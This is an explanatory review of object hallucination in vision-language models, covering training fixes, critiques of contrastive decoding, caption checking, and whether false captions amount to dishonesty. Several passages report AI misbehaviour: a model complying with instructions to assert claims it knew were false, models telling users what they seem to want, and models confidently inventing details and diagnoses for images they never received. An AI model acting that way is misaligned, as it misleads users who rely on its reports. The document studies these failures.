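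| Reward | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.9% | 27.1% | 71.3% |
| Low CHAIRi only | 14.4% | 6.3% | 20.6% |
| Precision and recall | 17.8% | 6.8% | 70.2% |

Rewarding a low CHAIRi alone taught the model to leave out most of the objects. When the reward also included recall, the model mentioned nearly as many of the real, labelled objects as before. For every 100 real objects, the original captions named about 37 false ones, while the new captions named about 7. Average length fell by about a quarter, from 110 to 81 tokens.

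The reward also worked when an object detector, rather than human labels, supplied the list of objects. CHAIRs, the share of captions with a false object, was then 22.3%, still far below the original rate. On Visual Genome, which has labels for many more kinds of object, CHAIRs fell from 72.0% to 43.0%.

These are large improvements, but the MSCOCO test measures almost exactly what the reward encouraged. The reward does not cover wrong colours or relations, and each result comes from a single training run. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can learn to name fewer objects that aren't in the image without losing recall, but weaker evidence about what caused the original errors, because a strong enough reward might correct an error whatever its cause.

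### Learning from human corrections

Preference training teaches a model from people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the pairs directly. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, using the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)])

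Here σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), and β sets how strongly the change in probabilities affects the loss. At the start of training, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41.

Yu and colleagues argue that models hallucinate partly because ordinary training gives them only examples to imitate and doesn't show them where a plausible detail becomes false. For their method, RLHF-V, annotators corrected the false parts of about 1,400 responses and left the rest mostly unchanged. The corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects. The researchers then trained the model with a version of DPO that weights the corrected words five times as heavily as the others.

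This training and the VQAv2 questions together cut the share of Muffin's descriptions with a false object from 50.5% to 12.2%. In the human check of 146 responses, the share fell less, from 33.6% to 21.9%. VQAv2 alone had not reduced this error, so the corrections probably did. A rating for detail fell from 79.7 to 75.3, but informativeness on another test rose from 33.4 to 40.0, so the model did not simply stop giving information.

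The model also needed fewer corrections than overall rankings to learn. Trained on 200 corrected responses, it hallucinated about as often as when trained on 2,200 pairs in which people had only chosen the better answer. A ranking does not show which words made an answer worse, so the model needs more examples to learn that.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the corrections reduced errors caused by expectations about a scene. They took the ten most common objects in each of four scenes (living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets) and compared how often models falsely mentioned them in images of that scene with how often they did so across all images. The rate was higher in the matching scene by an average of 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 1.7 for RLHF-V. They conclude that RLHF-V relies less on associations between scenes and objects.

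That conclusion depends on measuring the increase in percentage points. Averaged over the four scenes, LLaVA-1.5's rate rose from 21.8% to 31.0%, and RLHF-V's from 3.9% to 5.6%. RLHF-V names far fewer false objects everywhere, but a typical scene raises both models' error rates by a little over 40% in relative terms.

They also tested another suspected cause, the random cropping that developers often apply to training images to add variety. Cropping can remove an object that the caption still mentions. It raised the share of responses with any hallucination from 55.5% to 59.6%, but the share with a false object fell from 21.9% to 18.5%, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. That drop is only five responses, so the test provides little evidence either way about false objects.

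### Giving the reward model the facts

A reward model that cannot distinguish true answers from false ones may reward an answer that only sounds good. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) addresses this by giving the reward model additional facts, such as image captions and the correct options for multiple-choice questions. The resulting model is LLaVA-RLHF.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, 38.1% of LLaVA-RLHF's descriptions mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 63.0% for LLaVA. LLaVA-RLHF also scored higher on informativeness, 39.9 against 31.9. Human checkers still found some kind of hallucination in 72.6% of its responses, down from 80.8% for LLaVA. These comparisons measure the combined effect of preference training and the added facts, so they do not show how much the facts contributed.

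### Learning preferences without the image

Even when people choose the more accurate answer, a model may learn something other than accuracy from their choice. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with all the images removed. The two versions scored similarly on a test of hallucination and answer quality. The model could evidently learn most of what improved its score without the images, perhaps by picking up which style of answer people prefer.

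mDPO adds a second comparison to standard DPO, in which the request and the answer stay the same and only the image changes. One image is the original, and the other is a random crop covering less than 20% of it. Training rewards the model for raising the answer's probability more with the full image than with the crop. Because the text is identical, the model has to use the image to tell the two cases apart. Standard DPO can also lower the preferred answer's probability, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more, so mDPO includes a further term that discourages this.

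The table gives results on AMBER, a set of 1,000 images with detailed object labels. Coverage is the share of the labelled objects that the descriptions mention.

| Model and training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bunny, original | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny, DPO | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny, mDPO | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 34.5% | 55.1% |
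| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Bunny's descriptions became less complete, though Wang and colleagues call the loss minor. Naming fewer objects may explain some of the drop in hallucination, but not all of it. After mDPO, Bunny hallucinated only slightly more often than the original LLaVA-1.5 while covering far more of the objects. LLaVA-1.5 also hallucinated less after mDPO, and it lost no coverage. For these two models, the results support the idea that ordinary preference training makes too little use of the image.

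Instruction tuning has a similar weakness, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. In *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the question from the image, as well as the answer from the image and question together. They left out stock phrases unrelated to the image. They then compared the correct answer's log probability given the real image with its log probability given random noise. The difference grew by 9%, so the models were using the image somewhat more.

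Hallucination fell only slightly, by 2.2 percentage points on CHAIRs and 1.7 on CHAIRi. Either this shortcut causes only a small part of the problem or the new task removes only a small part of the shortcut.

### Training captions that say less

Some training captions contain details that the model cannot make out, so it learns to guess them. The clearest test comes from radiology, where editing the training reports to remove comparisons with earlier scans almost eliminated false references to such scans. For everyday photographs, the equivalent fix is to train on simpler captions or let the model end its captions earlier.

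Dai and colleagues took the first approach by pretraining on the short captions in Visual Genome. This greatly reduced false objects in unfamiliar images, but the captions also named an average of 0.24 fewer objects on those images and 0.08 fewer on MSCOCO. The model corrected "a soccer ball on a table" to "a soccer ball on the ground", but it avoided another error only by being vague, describing a printer as "a large black machine" instead of "a pair of scissors sitting on top of a piece of paper".

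Yue and colleagues took the second approach when they stopped penalising LLaVA-1.5 for ending a caption early. In results that Wang and colleagues collected for this method on AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 22.7%, while coverage fell only from 51.0% to 49.1%. However, on a separate test made up mostly of specific questions, the hallucination rate rose slightly, from 54% to 59%. This pattern would be expected if the method mainly stops the model from continuing after it runs out of things to describe, and doesn't improve its ability to recognise what is in the picture.

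### Do the gains carry over to newer models?

Much of the recent research uses old models. The 2026 study of metric-driven rewards trained InstructBLIP and LLaVA. *COPO* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning with a reward for "causal completeness", used InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, all from 2023. Zhou, Hong and colleagues relied largely on LLaVA-1.5 and related models. These results do not show that the same training would help newer models such as Qwen3-VL.

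The size of the benefit can vary even between models of the same period. When Yu and colleagues applied their human corrections to LLaVA, the share of responses with a hallucination fell by a relative 6% or so, compared with 26% for the full method on Muffin. Newer models also produce fewer false objects to begin with, which leaves less to correct. But *MM-RLHF* (2025) reports that leading multimodal models still seldom went through rigorous preference training, so there was probably room for improvement in early 2025.

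Rewards based on CHAIR could also teach a model to stop expressing doubt. CHAIR matches words, so it can count an object as hallucinated even when the caption says the object is uncertain or absent. This problem is greater with newer models, whose captions contain more hedges and negations.

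## Fixes that change how the caption is written or checked

Other fixes leave the trained model unchanged. Some change how it chooses words, and others correct the caption after the model has written it. Most word-choice methods assume that the language prior overrides the image, so researchers have taken the methods' success as evidence for that explanation. Two studies cast doubt on much of this evidence.

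### Subtracting the scores for a noisy image

The best-known method is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which dates from 2023. Its premise is that a model with a badly degraded image has to fall back on its language prior. Subtracting the word scores it gives in that state should then leave what the real image contributes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Add random noise to the image, enough to destroy much of its detail.
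2. For the next word, run the model once with the real image and once with the noisy one, using the same preceding words.
3. Combine the two scores for each possible word: (1 + α) × score with the real image − α × score with the noisy image.
4. Discard every word whose probability with the real image is less than β times that of the most probable word.
5. Choose from the remaining words, by sampling or greedy decoding.

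The model converts the scores into probabilities. A word whose score is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The usual settings are α = 1 and β = 0.1.

Suppose a photograph shows a plate of broccoli and a bowl, and the caption has reached "broccoli and a". These scores are invented:

| Word | Score, real image | Probability, real image | Score, noisy image | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
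| fork | 3.0 | 55% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| bowl | 2.8 | 45% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| trumpet | −2.0 | 0.4% | −8.5 | 4.5 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would write "fork". The noise hardly changes the score for "fork", which suggests that the word comes from the text. It lowers the score for "bowl" much more. "Trumpet" has the highest combined score only because the noisy image made a very unlikely word even less likely. The cutoff in step 4 removes "trumpet" because its probability, 0.4%, is below a tenth of 55%. That leaves "bowl" with a probability of 71% and "fork" with 29%.

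The method depends on noise affecting real objects more than false ones. If the look of the table had suggested a fork, noise would have weakened that cue too. With a noisy score of 1.0, "fork" would have a combined score of 5.0 and win by a wider margin.

Two related methods use the same formula and cutoff. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image in the second run but adds a misleading instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector". Self-introspective decoding (SID) gives the second run only the parts of the image that received the least attention.

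### More "yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined why these methods do well on POPE, the yes-or-no test. Their first comparison used LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, on questions about photographs from MSCOCO and images from another collection, GQA. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so the last column can be calculated from the other two.

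| Questions and method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO random, greedy only | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.1% |
| MSCOCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 7.8% |
| MSCOCO random, SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 4.4% |
| GQA adversarial, greedy only | 80.9% | 54.0% | 23.1% |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 35.3% |
| GQA adversarial, SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 27.9% |

Both methods made the model answer "yes" more often. This improved accuracy on the MSCOCO questions, where the model had been answering "no" too often, but reduced it on the GQA questions, where the model was already answering "yes" too often. On both sets, VCD made the model say more often that absent objects were present, the error it was supposed to prevent.

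With the noisy MSCOCO images alone, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" only 28.2% of the time, although the noise was supposed to make it say that objects that suit the scene were present. Subtracting scores that lean towards "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes".

To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that could not improve the model's vision. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. This was LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on MSCOCO, again with greedy decoding:

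| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy only | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| SID | 87.9% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Sham: added instruction | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

The rule for close calls beat VCD on all three versions of the test.

### The cutoff makes sampling nearly greedy

Many papers compare contrastive decoding with ordinary sampling, which also doesn't separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the cutoff. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 gives "no" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a cell phone that isn't there, so sampling still answers "yes" 8.8% of the time. The cutoff removes any answer with less than a tenth of the top answer's probability, here 9.1%, so the model always answers "no" even without the subtraction.

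Yin and colleagues therefore tested sampling with the cutoff alone. They used the GQA questions, on which LLaVA-1.5 leans less heavily towards "no". On the adversarial version, accuracy was 75.1% with plain sampling, 76.3% with the cutoff and 76.4% with full VCD. Greedy decoding did far better, at 80.9%. Across three models and three versions of the test, the cutoff produced between about half and nine-tenths of VCD's improvement, so their conclusion that it accounts for nearly all the gain is too strong.

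### Does the subtraction target false objects?

Bendre and colleagues examined how the subtraction affects individual answers and words. They began with the polling questions to which LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes". About 260 of these were about absent objects and 3,453 were about present ones. A targeted correction would push the false answers towards "no" more than the true ones.

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) barely distinguished false "yes" answers from true ones. When one of each was picked at random, VCD shifted the false one towards "no" relative to the true one 52.3% of the time (an AUC of 0.523), where chance is 50%. It pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes". An artificial correction built from a probe for the object's presence scored an AUC of 0.885, so the test could have detected a targeted correction.

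ICD and SID scored higher, at 0.639 and 0.691. ICD's changes were too small to matter, averaging under 0.2 when the typical gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" was about 3.2. SID pushed true answers towards "yes" by an average of 3.11 and false ones by 1.61, so it partly distinguished between them. But this did not improve its answers. When Bendre and colleagues applied SID's average adjustment to every question instead, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 86.4%.

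They then extended the critique to captions. Three models described 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail, and these were the shares of captions with a false object (CHAIRs):

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
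| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD and SID both include the cutoff, so comparing them with the cutoff alone isolates the effect of the subtraction. VCD's subtraction raised the hallucination rate by 4 to 5 percentage points in every model. SID's subtraction lowered it by 1.6 points for LLaVA-1.5 but raised it for the two newer models. Greedy decoding gave the best result for every model, and it needs only one run of the model.

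Sampling does not explain all of this. Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding in a different captioning test and found a false object in 21.6% of captions without VCD and 25.4% with it.

In a further control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and kept the cutoff. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 57.2% with VCD itself. It was 51.5% with noise matched to SID and 51.8% with SID itself. Random numbers contain no information about the picture, so the contrast does not seem to have added any useful information about it. They ran this control on only one model and do not report how many real objects the captions mentioned.

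The evidence about individual words is weaker. VCD had raised the scores of 66.5% of the false object words that LLaVA-1.5 wrote and 61.1% of the real ones. But raising a word's score makes the model more likely to write it, so the words in a caption will tend to be ones whose scores were raised. Also, a change in a word's score matters only relative to changes in other words' scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

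A fairer comparison uses the ten leading candidates at each step, whether or not the model wrote them. VCD's average adjustment to these candidates was almost the same for real and false objects in all three models, while SID's favoured real objects by 0.3 to 0.7. Bendre and colleagues conclude that contrastive adjustments carry no signal about hallucination. Their results support this for VCD but not for SID, which shows a weak signal in the right direction.

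### Replies and newer methods

Defenders can answer that noise is a poor way to expose the language prior and that a better contrast would work. Ren and colleagues designed NoLan for this purpose. It removes the image and subtracts the model's scores for the text alone. The simple version sets α, the strength of the subtraction, to 1. In NoLan-Plus, α ranges from 0.8 to 1.6 and is higher when the image changes the model's probabilities less. In practice it varies little. The average differences that Ren and colleagues report would give an α of about 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for right ones.

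NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on all three versions of POPE. However, Ren and colleagues compared it with sampling and other contrastive methods, but not with greedy decoding, a constant shift towards "yes" or random noise. The last column here comes from Yin and colleagues, who tested the same model on the same questions about MSCOCO photographs.

| Version | Sampling | NoLan-Plus | Greedy |
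|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Popular | 81.9% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |

Comparisons between papers can mislead, but NoLan-Plus and greedy decoding also match in the kinds of error they make. On the random version, NoLan-Plus had a precision of 97.3% and a recall of 76.1%, while the values calculated from the greedy figures are 97.3% and 76.3%. Ren and colleagues measured entropy and found that NoLan-Plus also concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. They take this as a sign of better calibration, but it would also make sampling behave more like greedy decoding.

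Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 83.7% to 88.6%, but the gain seems to come mainly from the model answering "yes" more often. The published precision and recall imply that it said "yes" to 6.4% of absent objects, up from 0.5%.

NoLan-Plus reduced hallucination in longer answers from 76% to 68% on a test of 96 questions, though again the baseline was sampling. Running the model without the image increased the time per token by 37%, compared with 65% for VCD.

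*Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply because it does compare its method, ACE, with greedy decoding. ACE pastes something out of place into the background of the picture, such as a car on a soccer field. It penalises words more heavily if this hardly changes the model's predictions, and it favours words supported by stable image features.

On LLaVA-1.5, 48.3% of captions contained a false object with greedy decoding and 40.4% with ACE. VCD and SID also did better than greedy decoding, at 45.5% and 44.5%, which contradicts Bendre and colleagues' results for the same model. The disagreement is unexplained, though different decoding settings or caption lengths could be responsible. On another model, Shikra, VCD was slightly worse than greedy decoding. These scores come without recall, so ACE's captions may also name fewer objects.

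Other recent work repeats the older comparisons. In *Mask What Matters*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026) hide the most prominent parts of the picture instead of adding noise. Their method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's adversarial version from 77.4% to 81.9%, while VCD raised it to 79.4%. But they did not compare their method with greedy decoding, the cutoff alone or random noise, and they did not measure hallucination rates in captions.

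Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, tested more directly whether false objects come from the text alone. If they do, the image should add much less to their log probability than to that of real objects. The researchers compared the log probability of each caption word with and without the image. On average, the image added 0.185 for hallucinated words, only slightly less than the 0.211 it added for grounded ones, and the measure separated the two with an AUC of only 0.574. So a method that penalises words for depending too little on the image will often penalise the wrong ones.

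Their own method, SAFE, still does this. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 56.2% with beam search to 53.0%, using about twice as much computation as comparable methods. The captions were also shorter, and the number of hallucinated tokens per 100 hardly changed, from 16.2 to 16.0.

### Redirecting attention and internal states

Some methods intervene before the model computes its word scores. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, found that models often wrote the same false object when given only the preceding text, without the image. Their method, PAI, raises the attention scores for the image before the model converts them into weights. With their setting for LLaVA, a score of 2 becomes 3 and a score of −2 becomes −1. PAI then subtracts a small part of the text-only prediction.

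Liu and colleagues tested PAI with greedy decoding, beam search and sampling, which helps separate PAI's effect from the decoding method's. They report substantially fewer hallucinations with PAI. When Ren and colleagues compared methods on the random version of POPE, PAI scored 86.3%, higher than sampling but slightly lower than the greedy result from Yin and colleagues.

OPERA modifies beam search by penalising candidate sentences in which attention concentrates too heavily on a few earlier words. It can also go back and choose a different word. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIRs from 56.2% to 50.5% and CHAIRi from 16.2% to 14.5% compared with ordinary beam search, the appropriate baseline. The captions were about a tenth shorter, but recall hardly changed, at 76.1% compared with 76.4%. This is a real but modest improvement on an old model.

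Steering changes the model's hidden states. Activation Steering Decoding, a method from 2025, pushes them away from patterns associated with hallucinated objects and towards patterns associated with correct ones. ACE also uses a form of steering, mixing hidden states computed from the stable image features into the middle layers. Its score of 40.4% reflects both this step and the contrastive step, so it does not show how much the steering contributed.

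### Separating a method's effect from its explanation

VCD was designed to improve polling scores by subtracting the language prior, and the scores did improve. This result is consistent with the prior causing object hallucination, but a shift towards answering "yes" or towards greedy decoding would produce the same improvement. A higher score can support one of these explanations over another only if the test includes a condition in which they predict different results.

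| Other possible reason for the gain | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| Sampling became less random | Greedy decoding, or the cutoff alone |
| The model answers "yes" more often | The same shift for every question |
| Any disturbance of the scores would help | Random noise of the same size |
| The captions name fewer objects | Recall and caption length |

OPERA's success does not show that concentrated attention causes false objects. In the October 2026 comparison of detectors, attention to earlier words mostly reflected a word's position in the caption.

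VCD did not isolate the language prior, because its noisy images made LLaVA-1.5 lean towards "no". Its failure therefore doesn't show that the prior is harmless. Experiments that vary the text and the image separately give better evidence about priors.

### Correcting the finished caption

A separate program can also check a caption after the model has written it. This check does not require knowing why the model made a mistake.

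LURE, from Zhou and colleagues' 2023 study, trains a second model to revise captions. Its design draws on the three factors they had linked to false objects: co-occurrence, uncertainty and position. According to Liu and colleagues, one component detects likely hallucinations before a reviser rewrites the text, and training that component requires extra data. A reviser trained on one model's typical errors may do worse on captions from a newer model that makes different errors.

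Woodpecker extracts the objects that a response mentions, uses separate vision models to look for them in the image, and passes the findings to a language model that rewrites the response. Ren and colleagues describe this as a five-stage process, with many of the stages relying on additional language and vision models. Each stage adds computation, and the reader has to wait for both the original caption and the correction.

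The benefit also depends on how many errors the captions contain. A hypothetical checker removes 80% of false objects and 5% of real ones. The table shows its effect on 100 objects named by an older model, 26 of them false, and on 100 named by a newer model, 7 of them false.

| Model | False objects removed | Real objects removed | False share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20.8 | 3.7 | 6.9% |
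| Newer | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.6% |

The checker makes both sets of captions more accurate. But for the newer model, almost half of the objects it removes are in the picture. A checker for a good captioning model therefore has to be very reliable when it rejects objects, including small or partly hidden ones that a detector can easily miss.

Detectors can also have the same biases as the captioning model. A detector that reports a sink because the room looks like a kitchen would confirm a hallucinated one. A checker that only looks for object names would wrongly change true statements such as "no cars are visible".

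When the checker finds no fork in the image, the reviser can delete "fork" from the caption or change it to "possibly a fork". Deleting it leaves out a real object if the checker was wrong, while with the hedge, the reader knows that the evidence is uncertain.

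## What honesty requires of a system that describes images

A caption that mentions a nonexistent bench is false, but it isn't necessarily dishonest. A person can mistake a low wall for a bench and still be honest, but someone who describes a scene without looking at it isn't being honest, even if the scene does contain a bench. Applying this distinction to a captioning model requires knowing what the caption was based on, as well as whether it matches the picture.

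### Accuracy, calibration, honesty and lying

A caption is accurate if it agrees with the picture, however the model arrived at the words.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things are true. Even a calibrated model can write false captions, because the word it chooses may have a low probability.

Honesty here means asserting only what one has grounds to believe. For a caption, those grounds are normally what the image shows. Misleading grounds can make an honest statement false, and a lucky guess can be true without being honest.

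Lying is more specific. A liar asserts something he or she believes to be false, usually to make someone else believe it. In the essay *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described bullshitters as neither honest nor liars, because they don't care whether what they say is true, while liars pay attention to the truth in order to hide it.

Anyone with the picture can check a caption's accuracy. Checking calibration also requires the model's probabilities, and judging honesty requires some knowledge of what the model based its words on. Lying seems to require beliefs and intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any.

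These qualities can change in opposite directions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model was less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs, but less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When its instructions called for a claim it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the claim fairly harmless.

### Three ways to invent a bench

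The same false bench can come about in different ways:

| What happened | Grounds for "bench" | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| The model mistook a low wall for a bench | Some, but misleading | No |
| An internal state marked the bench as absent | The evidence was against it | Only if that state is a belief and the model meant to mislead |
| The model had no image | None | Only if the model believed there was no image and meant to mislead |

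Mistaking a wall for a bench is not dishonest in itself, or every visual error would be. But a caption can still express too much certainty. If the image makes a bench only 60% likely, "a woman sitting on a bench" claims more than the evidence supports, and "a woman sitting on what may be a bench" would convey the uncertainty.

The hardest case is a model whose internal state marks the bench as absent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model concluded there that the image had no bench and then mentioned one in the caption, the caption would meet this definition. A successful probe is weaker evidence of deception, because it shows only that researchers can extract the information, not that the model uses it.

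Anthropic has a test of honesty that doesn't depend on a model's internal states. It asks a model whether a made-up concept exists and, separately, how people typically apply it. A model counts as dishonest if it denies that the concept exists when asked directly but answers the other question as though it does, because it is telling users what they seem to want to hear rather than what it believes.

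By that standard, LLaVA-1.5 was dishonest when it described a dining table and then, when asked, answered that there wasn't one, provided that the direct answer reveals what the model held true all along. The experiments do not establish that. A person who carelessly writes "table" and corrects it when asked has not lied. The case for dishonesty would be stronger if the model had first denied there was a table and then mentioned one in a caption later in the same conversation.

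A model that receives no image has no grounds for any claim about what the picture shows. Even if its description matched the photograph the user meant to send, it would be a lucky guess.

### Are language models indifferent to truth?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that Frankfurt's term "bullshit" suits language models better than "hallucination" does. In their view, ChatGPT's false statements are not failures of perception, because the system was never trying to report what it perceives. They call text produced without concern for truth "soft bullshit", and "hard bullshit" if it is also an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether it has intentions.

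Hicks and colleagues' argument applies well to a model without an image but poorly to the mistaken wall, because a captioning model's words depend on the picture. A different photograph usually leads to a different caption, and a better image encoder leads to fewer false objects. They could reply that training rewards the model for matching what people wrote, so the truth matters only when it helps to predict their words. This reply is convincing for a radiology model that writes "unchanged" without an earlier scan, but less so for everyday photographs, because people mostly write what they can see.

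In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024), Sarah Fisher accepts that language models can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that they need not do so if they have the right guardrails. On this view, the charge applies to particular systems rather than to language models in general.

Critics object that "hallucination" treats software as if it had a mind, and the same objection applies to "bullshit". Indifference to the truth is a fault in people because they could have cared about it. The soft version of the term avoids this problem because it requires nothing of the speaker's mind, but by that definition a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would also be bullshitting.

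Researchers can set aside some of the dispute by testing whether the caption would have been different if the object had been absent. They can do this without deciding whether the model has beliefs. The most extreme version of the test removes the whole image, which also rules out misperception.

### Asking about images that are not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images or mentioning in the prompts that they were missing. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, birds, paintings and licence plates. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"

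The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average across the categories, they confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

Many of the details were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting details.

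The rate depended heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common type of evaluation instruction, telling the model to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction is meant to keep answers close to the evidence, but it made them worse when there was no image, perhaps because it implies that there is one.

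Mirages were less common in the companies' chat products than when the researchers used the models through an API, the interface for software developers. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the chat products have extra safeguards. Adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" seemed to disable these safeguards.

One weakness of the measurement is that GPT-5, which judged the answers, looked only for an expression of uncertainty or a mention that the image was missing. It counted any answer with neither as a mirage, even if the answer treated the question as a general one. To reduce this problem, the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to some ambiguous questions. Their published examples leave little doubt that real mirages are common, but the exact rates are less certain.

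The models had no grounds for their answers, though they may have answered because a question about "this chest X-ray" implies that there is one. A radiologist who received an empty envelope would ask for the X-ray, as the models sometimes did.

Gemini 3 Pro tended to report disease when it described medical images it had not been given. Asadi and colleagues asked it to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely listed one attachment. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together were considerably more common. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Most moles are harmless, so the model was not just giving the most likely diagnosis for a random patient. One possible reason is that people write more about melanomas than about harmless moles, and a language prior reflects what people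 write.

### Is a mirage different from a hallucination?

Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage differs from a hallucination. In a hallucination, the system adds unsupported details within a valid "epistemic frame", the situation that the answer takes for granted. In a mirage, it invents the frame itself. For example, a system hallucinates if it adds a bench when describing a photograph of a woman on a phone. If it was given no photograph, its mistake is to assume that there is one. They add that a mirage can still lead to a correct answer, for instance when the wording of a question reveals the answer.

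The distinction is useful because a reader who learns that the image contains no bench can still trust some of the caption, but one who learns that there was no image should discard all of it. The remedy can also differ, since a simple program can check whether a request includes an image, while checking whether the image shows a bench requires vision.

The two errors may still have the same cause. In the Bayes example about the fork, an image that supplies no evidence leaves the word's probability at its prior. A missing image does the same to every word, so a mirage could be an extreme case of ordinary object hallucination.

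The main evidence for a separate mechanism comes from a comparison of two prompts. GPT-5.1 answered questions from three benchmarks without the images. The first prompt did not mention that the images were missing, while the second included this fact and an instruction to guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

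Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present. But the extra instruction also makes the prompt less like the benchmark questions the model may have seen in training, so the drop could come from poorer recall of the benchmark's patterns. They found that merely naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, so the wording of the prompt matters for other reasons. They tested only one model this way and acknowledge that their explanation of the mechanism is an inference.

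Some cases fall between having a relevant image and having none. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested models with blank and unrelated images as well as relevant ones. Across 14 models and 19,004 samples, the mirage rates were between 57.3% and 75.0%. If someone asks about a fracture and supplies a photograph of a beach, the image can't support an answer. If the image is another patient's chest X-ray, the model may describe it accurately and still mislead the user.

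*Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the term "mirage" to answers given when the right image is present. Nobody can observe such a mirage directly, so the paper compares the model's answers with and without the image. This can mislabel good answers as mirages. A model might answer "bench" without the image because people in parks often sit on benches, and give the same answer with the image because it shows one.

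### High scores without images

Mirages also make it harder to tell from a test score whether a model uses images at all. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models' scores averaged 70% to 80%. In every case, the accuracy without images was greater than the further gain from adding them.

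These figures are less dramatic after accounting for guessing. The VQA-RAD benchmark asks yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that got 80% right with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%. It would also get more points from guessing (50) than it gained from seeing the scans (30).

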